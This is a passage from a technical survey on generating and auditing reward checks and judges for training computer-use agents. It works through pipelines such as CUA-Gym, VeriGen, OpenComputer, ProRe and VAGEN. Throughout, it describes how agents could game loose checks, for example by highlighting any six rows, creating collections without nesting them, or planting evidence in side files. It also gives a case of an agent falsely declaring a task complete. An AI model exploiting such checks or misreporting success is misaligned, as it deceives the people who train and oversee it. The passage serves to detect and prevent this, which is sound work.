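The real benefit is probably smaller, because the two agents are not fully independent. Both read the same skill file, a document on how to build and inspect files for the application, so an error in that file can affect both. The Discriminator can also inspect the finished machines through a read-only interface, although the paper's abstract describes it as working from the task specification alone. It can't see how the Generator built the reference, but it can see the reference's contents and fit the check to them.

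The Generator revises its scripts in response to the Discriminator's review, so the Discriminator's mistakes can also end up in the scripts. If the Generator correctly raised only Ana's salary but the Discriminator misread the instruction, the review would list Ben's raise as missing. The Generator could then add it, and the two would agree on the wrong reading. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but the five conditions wouldn't prevent it.

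### Errors that pass all five conditions

Wang and colleagues' published reward scripts include checks that fit both states but are still too loose or too strict. One task asks the agent to copy 50 expenses from a PDF into a spreadsheet, recalculate each dollar amount, and highlight in yellow the rows where the stated amount is off by more than a cent. Six rows qualify. The reward script awards 0.20 if exactly six rows are yellow, whichever rows they are. In the column of recalculated amounts, it accepts any formula that contains a multiplication sign. An agent could highlight the wrong six rows, multiply the wrong columns and still score 1.

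In the same task, the check shows signs of having been fitted to the reference. The instruction asks for a file called `global_expenses.xlsx`, but the Generator's script saves the workbook under the task's internal ID. The reward script looks for that ID first and for the requested name only if it finds nothing. The instruction alone gives no reason to look for the ID, so the ID presumably came from the reference state or from a convention that both agents knew.

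Another published check is too strict. The task is to pad employee IDs to five digits with the spreadsheet function `TEXT`, and the script searches each formula for the string `00000`. An agent that wrote `=TEXT(A2,REPT("0",5))`, which builds the same five zeros, would get the same result but score 0.30, for referring to the right cells.

The scan for forbidden patterns doesn't catch such errors, because it targets code that verifies nothing, such as hard-coded successes, points awarded just because a file exists, and comments describing a check the code never performs. Counting yellow rows is a real computation, so it passes. Wang and colleagues list overly loose semantic checks among the remaining risks.

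After the loop, a panel of language models votes on each task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts the tasks the panel approves. The panel rejected about 3,100 tasks. The trial runs eliminated another 1,278, mostly because the model could never solve them or solved them too easily. About 88% of the tasks that passed the loop reached the final data set.

Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from when no run in a group fully succeeds, but each component of the reward must then be correct by itself. In one VS Code task, the agent must make the editor treat `*.config` files as JSON and `*.tmpl` files as HTML. The reward script gives 0.35 if the settings contain any file association. If every other run in the group scores 0, the policy learns to repeat even an irrelevant association.

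### Trying out the task before accepting it

*SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) presents VeriGen, which has no barrier of this kind. One agent, the proposer, reads documents about an environment and writes both the task and its check. VeriGen relies on two other agents to find the mistakes.

The judger reviews the proposal without running it, assessing whether the instruction is clear and meaningful and whether the check's logic is sound. The checker carries out the task in a live container, an isolated copy of the desktop system. It works from screenshots and the accessibility tree, the operating system's structured list of what is on the screen. It then reports whether the goal is reachable and whether the check evaluates the result correctly. The two reports determine whether the proposal goes through another round.

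The dry run can expose a problem that may not show up in CUA-Gym's two states. A script that writes a workbook directly may not produce the same file that a person would by working in LibreOffice. CUA-Gym's skill file for spreadsheets warns that its Python library stores formulas without calculating them, and that a filter added through the library doesn't hide any rows until LibreOffice opens the file. A check written around such a file can reject a correct workbook made in LibreOffice. In CUA-Gym, this would show up only in the trial runs after the loop, while VeriGen's checker works in the actual application from the start.

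VeriGen doesn't write a second check, so there is no independent code to compare with the first. If the proposer interprets "more than five years" as "at least five", the judger or checker has to notice the mistake by reading, and both are language models.

VeriGen also uses the policy's attempts to adjust task difficulty. After training a model on the initial pool, Lv and colleagues collect its runs on a subset of the tasks. When the model fails a task, VeriGen finds the first step where it went wrong and splits the task into smaller ones, each with its own starting state and check. When the model succeeds, VeriGen groups similar tasks, such as several edits to one spreadsheet, and chains their instructions and checks into a harder task. Errors in any of the original checks carry over to the chained task.

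The full process produced more than 24,000 verifiable tasks and nearly 3,000 that Lv and colleagues consider good enough for reinforcement learning. They don't say how many tasks each filter removed. The judger and checker test whether a task is sound, and a further filter tests whether it suits the current model. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model attempts every task, and Lv and colleagues drop those it passes too rarely or too often, giving 10% and 90% as example limits.

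Like the success-rate curricula in the previous section, this filter relies on the verifier's verdicts. It removes a check that always passes or always fails, but if a check wrongly passes 20% of the attempts, the filter keeps the task even when the model never actually completes it.

During training, the sampler prefers tasks near a 50% success rate. It gives a task with measured rate $\hat p$ the weight

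$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat p - 0.5)^2}{2 \cdot 0.25^2}\right).$$

The weight is 0.49 at 20% and 1 at 50%. As the policy learns to exploit the faulty check, the sampler would therefore choose the task about twice as often, until the exploit becomes so reliable that the weight falls again.

### Reading the state of real applications

CUA-Gym's reward scripts each contain their own code for reading files and settings. OpenComputer, the desktop benchmark from the previous section, instead shares such code among all the tasks for an application. For each application, a coding agent writes a Python module of commands, called endpoints, that run inside the virtual desktop and return structured data. Some endpoints report part of the state, such as the contents of a cell, and others report whether one condition holds. Each task's checks are calls to these endpoints.

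To build the module, the agent lists everything the application stores and finds the most reliable way to read each item. Wei and colleagues name six channels, described here with typical uses:

| Channel | What a check can read through it |
|---|---|
| Browser debugging protocol | Tabs, page contents and cookies in a running browser |
| D-Bus, the message system that Linux programs use to communicate | Properties that a running program publishes, such as a media player's current track |
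| UNO, LibreOffice's programming interface | The open document, including formulas and formatting |
| SQLite databases | Bookmarks, history, preferences and libraries |
| Saved files | Workbooks, musical scores, 3D scenes and configuration files |
| Accessibility state | The text and status of elements on the screen |

The result of a check can depend on the channel it uses. UNO reads the document as it is currently open in LibreOffice, including unsaved edits, so if the instruction includes saving, the check should read the file instead. UNO also returns the calculated value of a formula, which may not be available to a Python library that reads the file.

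The agent tests each endpoint against the real application before any task uses it. The tests include cases that should pass, cases that should fail, and common accidents such as a missing file or an application that isn't running. Endpoints therefore get much broader testing than CUA-Gym scripts, which the loop runs on only two states. However, because tasks share endpoints, one faulty endpoint affects every task that calls it. In the photo program darktable, an endpoint looked for tags in the wrong database and failed an agent that had tagged its photos correctly.

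Even with reliable endpoints, a task's checks may not cover its instruction. In one OpenComputer task, the agent has to create three nested collections in the reference manager Zotero. Three of the published checks confirm that the collections exist, and two confirm that each is inside the right parent. The reward is the share of checks that pass, so an agent that creates all three collections without nesting them would score 0.6.

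The checks for a task in the music notation program MuseScore are less thorough. The agent must arrange a piano tune for four instruments, with an exact list of pitches for the viola and cello. The correct score has 52 notes, and one check requires at least that many. None of the nine published checks tests pitch, so a score with 52 notes at the wrong pitches could pass all of them. Wei and colleagues call these checks representative, so the full task may include others.

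### Websites built with their checks in mind

With real software, whoever writes a check has to find out where the application keeps its state. A pipeline that also generates the application can decide that in advance. CUA-Gym includes 94 recreated web applications modelled on products such as Slack, Gmail and Jira. One agent researches the product and writes a specification, another writes the code, and a third tries every interactive element in an automated browser. The coding and testing agents repeat their work until no serious faults remain.

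All 94 sites have the same interface for inspecting state. A setup script sends the starting data, and after the run a single request returns the initial state, the current state and a list of the fields that changed. The list leaves out fields that change when someone only views a page, such as the time of the last visit. A check can then be as short as adding 0.25 if the first channel's name has changed to "engineering".

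The list could also reveal damage, because it includes changes that nobody asked for. But Wang and colleagues' template only adds points for expected changes, so the check's author has to decide to test for unwanted ones.

Wei and colleagues describe InfiniteWeb, another pipeline from 2026, as also generating whole websites, together with tests designed around the tasks. It instruments the site's code to record progress, which can capture things the final state doesn't show. For example, if an agent has to buy the cheapest product, a log of the product pages it opened could distinguish an agent that compared prices from one that happened to click the right product first. But the logging has to cover every legitimate route. If the site also shows prices in its search results, an agent could compare them there without opening any product pages.

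GUI-Genesis, another 2026 pipeline, rebuilds mobile apps as small web applications, one per task, with the validation code included. Wang and colleagues list 969 tasks for GUI-Genesis and 600 for InfiniteWeb, both with code-based rewards. Building a new application for each task makes the state easy to read but limits reuse, while a CUA-Gym site can support many tasks by loading different starting data.

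Tasks on these websites are easier to check, but the sites are less realistic. CUA-Gym's versions have no login, network delays, rate limits or rare server failures, all of which an agent has to deal with on real sites. Generating the application adds another possible source of error. If a button the task needs doesn't work, a correct check will fail every attempt, and the task will look too hard.

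### Where a model still decides

All of these pipelines use only code to decide whether a run succeeded or how much partial credit it earns. They differ in how they use models before training and for work other than scoring.

| Pipeline | Who writes the check | Where models judge before training | What scores a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUA-Gym | An agent that can't see the scripts for the states | Review rounds, panel vote, comparison with a vision-language judge in trial runs | Code, from 0 to 1 |
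| VeriGen | The agent that proposes the task | Review of the logic, dry run in a container | Code |
| UI-Mate | An agent separate from the one that builds the states | Generation checks and a later audit | Code, 0 or 1 |
| OpenComputer | Agents that write endpoints and the checks that call them | Debugging of the checks | Code, share of checks passed |
| InfiniteWeb, GUI-Genesis | The pipeline that generates the site | Not covered here | Code |

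During reinforcement learning, UI-Mate can use a teacher model to read the runs in a group and mark which steps made progress, caused an error or recovered from one. The training algorithm then gives more weight to the steps that mattered. The weights are never negative and average one within each run, so a mistake by the teacher can move credit from one step to another but can't turn a failure into a success. If no run in the group passed the check, the algorithm ignores the teacher.

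A model has more influence over UI-Mate's supervised training, which comes before reinforcement learning. A multimodal judge identifies each result that the instruction asks for and keeps a recorded run for training only if the screenshots and actions support all of them. The policy has therefore already learned from runs that a model approved when it starts reinforcement learning, where the rewards come from code.

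OpenComputer needs a model at scoring time only for the 17 tasks with visual conditions that Wei and colleagues left out of the benchmark. CUA-Gym checks some visual requirements in code by reading properties such as a chart's type, its data range and whether its axes have titles.

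## Auditing generated checks with a judge and with people

When a language model writes the checks, the pipeline tests each one on a few prepared states, but some wrong checks still pass. An audit is used to find them before training begins. Wei and colleagues describe OpenComputer's audit, called self-evolving verification, in detail. It uses a model judge to find mistakes in the code, although the judge makes more mistakes than the code does.

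### Comparing verdicts on a frozen final state

For each application, Wei and colleagues generate about 15 easy-to-medium tasks that a strong agent should be able to solve. The agent attempts each task, and the pipeline saves the recorded run and the final state. These stay fixed, so if a later version of the check gives a different verdict, the new code is the cause.

A language model judge inspects the run and the final state and decides whether each completion condition holds. The check runs separately on the same state. A comparator matches the two sets of verdicts and attributes each disagreement to the agent or to the check. The pipeline repairs the check if it is wrong, and discards the disagreement if the agent failed and the judge missed it.

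A repair may change the check's code, the endpoints it calls or their documentation, but not the run, the saved state, the task or the expected result, because making the task easier would also end the disagreement. The pipeline reruns the repaired check on the saved state, for up to three rounds. It also records the wrong assumption and its correction for later work on the same application.

In the darktable example from the previous section, the agent had to import three photos, tag them all `batch_processed` and give them one, three and five stars. The judge marked all ten conditions as met, while the check passed only six. The other four concerned the tag. The check looked for the tag definitions in `library.db`, but darktable stores them in `data.db`, so the query ended in a missing-table error, which the check counted as a failed condition. After the repair, all ten conditions passed.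 If the check had reported the database error separately from its verdicts, a developer could have found the bug without a judge.

On the project page, Wei and colleagues describe a looser repair loop, which may also edit the task specification. A builder who uses it should review those edits by hand.

### How a less accurate judge improves the check

Wei and colleagues ran the audit on 450 calibration tasks. The judge and the check disagreed on at least one condition in 159 of them, and the pipeline attributed 76 of these cases to the check. It repaired 68 of the 76 over three rounds (47, 15 and 6) and left 8 unrepaired. In the other 83 cases the agent was at fault, so the judge had presumably passed something the agent hadn't done.

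The judge was therefore wrong in slightly more than half of the disagreements. On 120 runs that people also labelled, the judge agreed with the human verdict 79.2% of the time. The checks agreed with it 85.2% of the time before the repairs and 94.1% afterwards.

It may seem odd that the weaker verifier could improve the stronger one, but it only has to make its mistakes on different runs. Suppose the errors are independent, with the check wrong on 14.8% of runs and the judge on 20.8%. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

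$$0.148 \times 0.792 + 0.852 \times 0.208 = 0.117 + 0.177 = 0.294.$$

The check and the judge would disagree on 29% of runs, and the check would be wrong in 40% of those. The calibration figures are 35% and 48%. A reviewer sampling runs at random would find a check error in about one in seven, compared with nearly one in two among the disagreements. Reviewing all the disagreements would find 79% of the check's errors, missing only those where the judge was wrong too.

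If the pipeline rewrote the check to match the judge every time, however, agreement with people would fall towards 79%. The gain depends on the attribution step, which is easier than judging a whole run because it concerns one specific claim, such as "this tag does not exist", that a query on the saved state can settle. Wei and colleagues don't report how often the attribution was right.

Evidence from coding tasks suggests that attribution is harder for checks that are too lenient. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude and GPT models reviewed the tests that score programming tasks. They largely agreed on which tasks contained a suspect test assertion, with a Cohen's κ of 0.80, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed less about which of 1,854 patches that had passed the tests were incorrect. Claude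 called 705 incorrect and GPT called 1,088, with a κ of 0.50. A builder who relies on one judge to find lenient checks would get quite different repairs depending on the model.

### From conditions to whole tasks

In the comparison on 120 runs, small errors on individual conditions also added up over whole tasks. The final checks beat the judge by about 5 points on individual conditions (97.3% against 92.2%) but by 15 points on whole tasks (113 runs against 95).

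A task counts as complete only if every condition holds, so an error on one condition can change the verdict. At the benchmark's average of 6.9 conditions per task, the 120 runs contain about 830 conditions. The checks would have been wrong on about 22 of them and the judge on about 65. These errors led to 7 wrong task verdicts from the checks and 25 from the judge. Independent errors would have led to more wrong verdicts, partly because real errors cluster. In darktable, for example, one bug caused four conditions to fail.

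All-or-nothing scoring turns errors on individual conditions into false negatives more easily than into false positives. A successful run with seven conditions fails if the check wrongly rejects any one of them, while a run that missed two conditions passes only if the check wrongly accepts both. OpenComputer gives partial credit, so each error on a seven-condition task shifts the reward by about a seventh, regardless of the results on the other conditions. The darktable agent would have earned 0.6 instead of 1.

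The judge reads the text of the run to pick the steps most likely to matter, scores each condition from screenshots of those steps, and can request more. Some of its errors came from details that are hard to see. In one spreadsheet, the agent typed "alpha beta" into a single cell when the task called for two adjacent cells, and the sheet still looked plausible. In a terminal task, the decisive evidence was an error line and a missing output file. A screenshot shows only part of the terminal's output, whereas code can read the log and the file system directly.

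### Whether the before-and-after comparison is independent

The increase from 85.2% to 94.1% is evidence that the audit works only if the repairs didn't use the 120 test runs. Wei and colleagues generated the 450 calibration tasks separately and used them only to probe the checks, which suggests that the repairs were independent of the test runs. But they also apply the same repair procedure to randomly chosen tasks in the finished benchmark, and they don't say whether they excluded the 120 tasks.

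If some of those tasks went through repair, the second figure is too optimistic. For this reason, *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of automatic detectors for agent behaviour, treats agreement on runs used to revise a detector as an upper bound.

By a rough calculation, if the judge exposes 79% of the check's errors and the pipeline repairs 89% of those, agreement on the repaired tasks would rise from 85.2% to about 96%. Tasks that only share endpoints with the calibration tasks should gain less, since a fix to one task's own logic doesn't carry over to others. The reported 94.1% is close to the figure for repaired tasks, so either most errors were in shared endpoints or some of the 120 tasks had been repaired.

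The gain is unlikely to be noise. It amounts to about 11 of the 120 runs, although 85.2% of 120 isn't a whole number (102 runs would be 85.0% and 103 would be 85.8%). If the repairs corrected 11 verdicts and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in a thousand times. If they corrected 15 and spoiled 4, it would do so about once in fifty times.

### Errors that produce no disagreement

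This kind of audit misses mistakes that the judge and the check share. Those mistakes most likely come from the list of conditions, because both verifiers use it. For example, none of the published checks for the MuseScore task in the previous section tests pitch, and the same list gives neither a judge nor human annotators a reason to look at it. The 113 matches out of 120 therefore show that the checks evaluate the listed conditions well, but not that the lists cover the instructions. To test coverage, someone has to judge the whole run from the instruction alone.

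The audit of coding tasks also re-examined a random sample of the tasks it had already cleared, plus every cleared task that no agent had ever solved. These re-examined tasks account for 4 of the audit's 213 confirmed or contested findings of overly strict tests. Never-solved tasks deserve the extra attention because 83.1% of them were flawed, compared with 28.0% of the tasks that agents sometimes solved, counting repaired tasks as flawed.

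The choice of calibration tasks hides other errors. Because the tasks are easy and the agent is strong, most of the saved states should be successes. These can reveal checks that are too strict, but finding checks that are too lenient requires failed runs. Early in training, the policy fails most of its attempts, often in ways a strong agent doesn't. Adding runs from a weaker agent, ideally the starting policy, would test the checks on the failures they will have to reject.

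Finally, a repair can end a disagreement without fixing anything. If a check wrongly marks a condition as failed, rewriting it to pass every time makes it agree with the judge on the saved state. Each repair therefore also needs testing on states that should fail. In Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a set of synthetic websites for training computer-use agents, agents assign each failure to the database, the backend, the frontend, the task text or the verifier, repair that layer, and undo the repair if it makes something else worse. This helps with ambiguous instructions because the agents can rewrite the task text, while a procedure limited to the verifier has to choose one reading. But the loop runs until the pass rate stops rising, and an overly lenient check also raises the pass rate. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a useful safeguard from work on model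 judges, in which an automated search could change the judge's prompts and code only if the false positive rate didn't rise.

### Testing checks on altered states

Tencent's pipeline for UI-Mate creates the missing states. After a check has passed on the reference state and failed on the initial state, a separate refinement stage splits its single verdict into one result per requirement, then tests the check with two kinds of probe. A hard-negative probe changes a successful state into a plausible but wrong one, which the check should reject. An alternative-positive probe builds a different correct result, which the check should accept.

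In the salary task, where only Ana should get a raise, a hard negative would also raise Ben's salary. This would expose the narrow check that tests only Ana's new salary, because that check would accept the result. An alternative positive could type 51,500 into Ana's cell instead of using a formula, which would expose a check that requires a formula. Both probes depend on a model reading the instruction correctly. If the model misreads it as also covering Ben, it will build the wrong probes.

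Real runs provide further evidence, such as a file format missing from the reference state. The refinement stage may repair the check, the set-up, the reference state or, if the goal is ambiguous, the instruction. Each change has to pass the original test and the probes again, and the pipeline reverts changes that fix one problem but make the check harder to inspect or less faithful to the task. *UI-Mate* doesn't report, in its description of this stage, how many checks failed a probe or how many repairs succeeded, so its yield can't be compared with the 68 repairs in OpenComputer.

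The Tencent team followed a stricter procedure for the 100 office tasks in its benchmark, OSWorkerBench. The checks have 1 to 13 checkpoints each, with an average of 4.86. The team tested them on the initial state, a complete solution, partly finished states and states with errors such as wrong values or unrequested actions. It set the expected score for each state before running the check, so nobody could adjust the expectation to fit the result. Human reviewers then compared the scores with runs by several agents, and any mismatch led to a revision and more tests.

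Builders can often produce such states with little effort by damaging a correct solution. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed the last database-changing action from a run, dropped one line from a correct patch, cut a solution script short, or corrupted one output file. They also deleted individual checks from a verifier to see whether any of their test states would reveal that the check was missing. If none does, the test states cannot show whether that check works.

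### What human labels reveal

Lv and colleagues had experts review 160 runs on tasks from VeriGen, ten for each of 16 applications. The generated checks matched the experts on 82.5% of runs. That is close to OpenComputer's 85.2% before repair, although the tasks, agents and labelling differed. They also report that 94.5% of the generated checks execute, but this is evidently little evidence that the verdicts are right.

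The overall figure hides a serious problem in the 100 runs on OSWorld applications:

| | Check: pass | Check: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: success | 69 | 13 | 82 |
| Experts: failure | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The checks passed half of the failed runs. Agreement was 78%, lower than the 82% that a check passing everything would have reached. Cohen's κ makes the weakness visible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 0.78 \times 0.82 + 0.22 \times 0.18 = 0.68.$$

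Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the checks and the experts each marked runs as successful. With $p_o = 0.78$, κ is 0.31. On the 60 runs in scientific applications, agreement was 90% and κ was 0.80. The OSWorld sample contains only 18 failures, so the true share of failures that the checks pass could plausibly be from 26% to 74%. Even at 26%, a policy that usually fails would receive a lot of reward for failed runs.

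Human labels contain errors too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* re-examined 30 runs that another benchmark's annotators had marked as successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures. Careful screening doesn't remove every error. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 coding tasks from SWE-bench, and that the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

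### A labelling routine for the builder

The 113 matches out of 120 have an exact 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 98%. The judge's 95 matches give 71% to 86%, so the two intervals don't overlap. But the figure for the checks combines both kinds of error, and the number a builder needs most is the share of failed runs that pass. Precision there depends on the number of failed runs in the sample:

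| Failed runs labelled | 95% interval if the check passes none of them | 95% interval if it passes 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0–12% | 2–27% |
| 60 | 0–6% | 4–21% |
| 100 | 0–4% | 5–18% |
| 200 | 0–2% | 6–15% |

For a first audit, a reasonable sample is about 200 labelled runs, split evenly between runs the check passed and runs it rejected.

1. Draw the runs at random from the policy that will be trained, with one run per task. Several runs of the same task share one check, so they add little information about the pool.
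2. Have two people label each run independently from the instruction, the recording and the final state, without seeing the check's verdict. The audit of coding tasks did this for 105 items. In the audit of behaviour detectors, by contrast, the reviewer saw the automatic labels and confirmed all of them in one step for 67 of 90 runs, which favours agreement.
3. Weight the results by how often the check passes runs. Suppose it passes 30% of all runs, and the labels confirm 90 of the 100 passes and 95 of the 100 rejections. In 1,000 runs, there would be 30 false positives among 695 real failures, or 4.3%, and 35 false negatives among 305 real successes, or 11.5%. These are also the rates needed to correct a success-rate curriculum.
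4. Keep these runs out of the repair process. Use disagreements with the judge on other tasks to find and fix bad checks, then label a new sample to measure the result.

The labels also help decide whether a repair is worthwhile. An accepted task costs about one dollar to produce with VeriGen, so dropping a task with a doubtful check is usually cheaper than having a person repair it. A faulty endpoint is usually worth repairing because many tasks call it.

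## Letting the judge inspect the device

Some tasks in a training pool have no usable state check, perhaps because nobody has written one, the generated one failed its audit, or the result is on a company's server that code can't query. For these tasks, an inspecting judge can gather the missing evidence while the device is still in its final state.

### Choosing the queries after the run

Whoever writes a state check has to do so before anyone attempts the task. Zhang and colleagues define the generator as receiving the task and the initial state, but no attempt or final state. It therefore has to predict where the application will put the result and what forms a correct result can take. The darktable check, for example, looked in the wrong database.

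An inspecting judge picks each query after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. In a simplified version of the notation that Shi and colleagues use, the judge $J$ tests a condition $c$ in a loop:

$$a_t = J(c, H_{t-1}), \qquad o_t = \text{Tool}(a_t, S_{\text{env}}), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \oplus (a_t, o_t).$$

At step $t$, the judge chooses an action $a_t$, such as a shell command, based on the history $H_{t-1}$. The tool runs it on the device and returns an observation $o_t$, which is added to the history. If a query finds no file, the judge can search elsewhere in the next one.

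A judge that operates the phone can also check results that code can't, for example by opening the cart in a commercial shopping app to see what is in it.

The drawback is that an inspecting judge may check different things in different runs, whereas a state check applies the same code to every run in a GRPO group. The judge's mistakes are therefore less likely to repeat across a whole group, but they add noise to comparisons within it.

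### ProRe sends a second agent to look

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an early design of this kind, uses a general-purpose model, the reasoner, to plan the inspection and a GUI agent to carry it out. The reasoner reads the instruction, works out what should be true if the task is done, and writes a short probing task. For "take two photos", the probing task is to find newly taken photos in the gallery.

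The GUI agent performs the probing task on the device, then summarizes the original run and its own findings as short claims, such as "two photos from after 11:00 appear in the gallery". The reasoner discards claims that are irrelevant or describe something the GUI agent did by accident, like a stray tap on "Save". It compares the remaining claims to see whether the findings confirm or contradict what the original run seemed to achieve, then gives a verdict.

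The design relies on looking being easier than doing. Dai and colleagues gave the same phone agent, V-Droid, both the original tasks and the probing tasks:

| Benchmark | Success on original tasks | Success on probing tasks | Average steps, original | Average steps, probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 53.6% | 66.7% | 14.7 | 6.2 |
| MobileAgentBench | 44.0% | 64.0% | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| AndroidLab | 27.5% | 65.9% | 11.8 | 6.1 |

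V-Droid still failed about a third of the probing tasks. Even so, ProRe's verdicts on more than 3,000 recorded runs were right 93.7% of the time on average, compared with 88.4% for the best passive judge. The reasoner also receives claims about the original run, which probably helps when a probe fails.

Accuracy depended on the choice of models. On V-Droid's runs, it was 93.1% with V-Droid as the probing agent and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner. Replacing either the probing agent with UI-TARS-72B or the reasoner with GPT-5 lowered it to 86.2%. The best passive judge reached 89.6%, apparently on the same runs, so inspection with poorly matched models can be worse than no inspection.

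The published probing tasks also vary in quality. For moving `holiday_photos.jpg` between folders, the probing task is to check that the file is in the new folder and no longer in the old one. For moving a note in the app Markor, it is only to find the note in the new folder, so a copy would also pass. For deleting duplicate expenses while keeping one of each, it is to confirm that the list has no duplicates, which would also be true if the agent had deleted every expense. The claims about the original run may catch some of these failures.

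Dai and colleagues also tested ProRe on desktops, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the probing agent. ProRe judged 92% of 100 OSWorld tasks correctly, against 88% for the best passive judges, a difference of four runs.

### VAGEN reads the recording first

ProRe probes the device for every run, even when the recording already settles the question. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, consider this wasteful. They also point out that ProRe's reasoner plans its probe without seeing the run or the device, so the probing task may not fit what is there. Their system, VAGEN, uses one model for the whole inspection and moves from cheap evidence to expensive evidence in three stages:

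1. The judge reads the instruction, a summary of the run and the last screenshot. It uses no tools.
2. If that doesn't settle the verdict, it retrieves earlier screenshots that the summary suggests are important.
3. If the recording is still inconclusive, it probes the device with shell commands, Python code or the graphical interface. Its prompt tells it to try shell and Python before clicking.

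The judge stops as soon as it rates the evidence sufficient, so a judge that accepts the last screenshot too readily will never inspect the device. It also labels its verdict as low, medium or high confidence, but this label doesn't determine whether it moves to the next stage. Cui and colleagues use the label only to choose between several attempts by a deployed agent, not in training.

The summary reduces the risk that the agent's own account misleads the judge. A separate model call condenses each step into one sentence about what was on the screen and what the agent did, leaving out its plans and reasoning. Removing the summary lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but by 2.2 points on runs by the weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B, whose commentary contains more errors. This difference matters for reinforcement learning because the policy is weak when training begins. *StateAct*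 (2026) describes a stricter safeguard. When its desktop agent declares a task finished, a separate checker, given only the instruction, inspects the machine and rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created.

One case from Cui and colleagues shows all three stages. The user wanted Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode switched on. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the toggle, but the panel closed, and the agent declared success. The judge retrieved two earlier screenshots, which showed the toggle off and then an empty desktop. It took a new screenshot and noticed a software-update notification, which made it doubt that the mode was on. It opened the power menu by mistake, closed it, found the right panel and saw that the toggle was still off. It then confirmed this with several shell commands. The judge's inspection took about twice as many steps as the agent's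 run.

### How accurate VAGEN is, and against which labels

Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. All the judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5. VAGEN agreed with the benchmark's scripts on 83.1% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.0% of runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B. It agreed with human labels on 92.9% and 93.4% of runs, respectively.

Most of that gap comes from errors in the scripts. Cui and colleagues audited every run the scripts passed and found no mistakes. Two annotators then reviewed the runs the scripts had failed, and both judged 34 of Claude's successful. In one, the agent had changed Chrome's language through the shell instead of the menus. In another, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it and chose "Mount Huashan", which was missing from the script's list of accepted names.

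The scripts therefore agreed with people on 327 of the 361 runs, or 90.6%, slightly less often than VAGEN did. The reported accuracies also imply that VAGEN matched the human verdict on nearly all of the other 34. Those runs were probably clear successes, since the script's verdict stood unless both annotators rejected it.

The comparison with other judges on Claude's runs uses the human labels. About 125 of the runs were failures, and the number of these that each judge passed can be calculated from its precision and recall.

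| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Failed runs passed | Screenshots per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI (passive, last 15 screenshots) | 83.7% | 87.1% | 88.2% | about 31 | 14.1 |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 90.0% | 90.8% | about 24 | 24.2 |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 94.0% | 95.2% | about 14 | 11.9 |

VAGEN processed fewer screenshots than the passive judge because it selected which ones to open, but it generated more text, with 1,218 output tokens per verdict compared with 832. It took 17.4 steps on average, while the agent took 28.5 to attempt the task.

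On AndroidWorld, VAGEN can use only screenshots and the graphical interface. It judged 93.1% of Claude's runs correctly, compared with 91.4% for ProRe, a difference of two runs across 116 tasks.

Cui and colleagues also removed tools one at a time and scored the judges against the scripts. On Claude's runs, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5% when the judge could not probe the device at all, only slightly above ZeroGUI's 77.2%. Accuracy was 79.4% without just the graphical interface and 82.0% without just shell and Python. The interface therefore accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. It also accounted for most of the judge's steps, which fell from an average of 17.4 to 7.2 without it. Shell and Python mainly reduced the number of screenshots the judge needed per verdict, from 18.7 to 11.9.

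Taking a majority vote over repeated inspections improved VAGEN more than voting improved the other judges. Voting barely helped the passive judges that Andrade and colleagues tested, but separate inspections can take different routes and find different evidence. Cui and colleagues instruct the judge not to change anything that matters to the verdict, so that several inspections can share one device.

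### IRA checks one condition at a time

Shi and colleagues' Interactive Reward Agent (IRA) receives the instruction and only the first and last screenshots of the run, and proposes a list of completion conditions. It tests each condition on the device, using the loop described above, and marks it as met only if it finds explicit evidence. The reward is the share of conditions met. IRA counts a run as a success if the reward is above a threshold, and the choice of threshold matters when combining verdicts.

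IRA has three groups of tools:

- System tools run shell commands, read files and return the accessibility tree.
- Application tools extract the contents of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, or read the settings of a particular program.
- GUI tools click, type and scroll. The prompt tells IRA to use them as a last resort.

IRA made little use of the specialized application tools. When it ran on GPT-5.5, 83% of its tool calls were shell commands.

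If the judge proposes conditions after the run, the last screenshot could influence what it requires, because the screenshot shows what the agent did. Shi and colleagues' design does not rule this out. Andrade and colleagues avoid it by having the model describe a completed task before it sees the run. As a compromise, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, let the judge explore the device first but take the requirements only from the instruction. If the user asks for a saved note, the judge may discover which folder the app uses, but it doesn't require the note to be in that folder.

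#### The spreadsheet that did not refresh

In the spreadsheet run from the first section, a passive judge using GPT-5.5 gave correct work a score of 0 because the window hadn't refreshed. The task was to copy the numbers in the "Old ID" column to a new column and pad them with zeros to seven digits, without changing anything else.

With the same model, IRA needed two queries. It first listed the files in the home directory and found the workbook. It then ran a short Python script that printed each cell's contents, format and type. Rows 2 to 30 of the new column contained the padded values, for example `0000076` for 76 and `0003604` for 3604. The sheet had no data beyond the new column, which was evidence that the agent hadn't written in the blank region. IRA gave the run a score of 1.

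A cell can display `0000076` because it contains that text or because it contains the number 76 with a format that adds zeros. The screen might not show which, but the script's output could, because it included the type and format read from the file along with the value.

#### The VLC setting that had to survive a restart

In the VLC run from the first section, IRA had to check whether the minimal interface, which hides the playback controls, would still be on after a restart.

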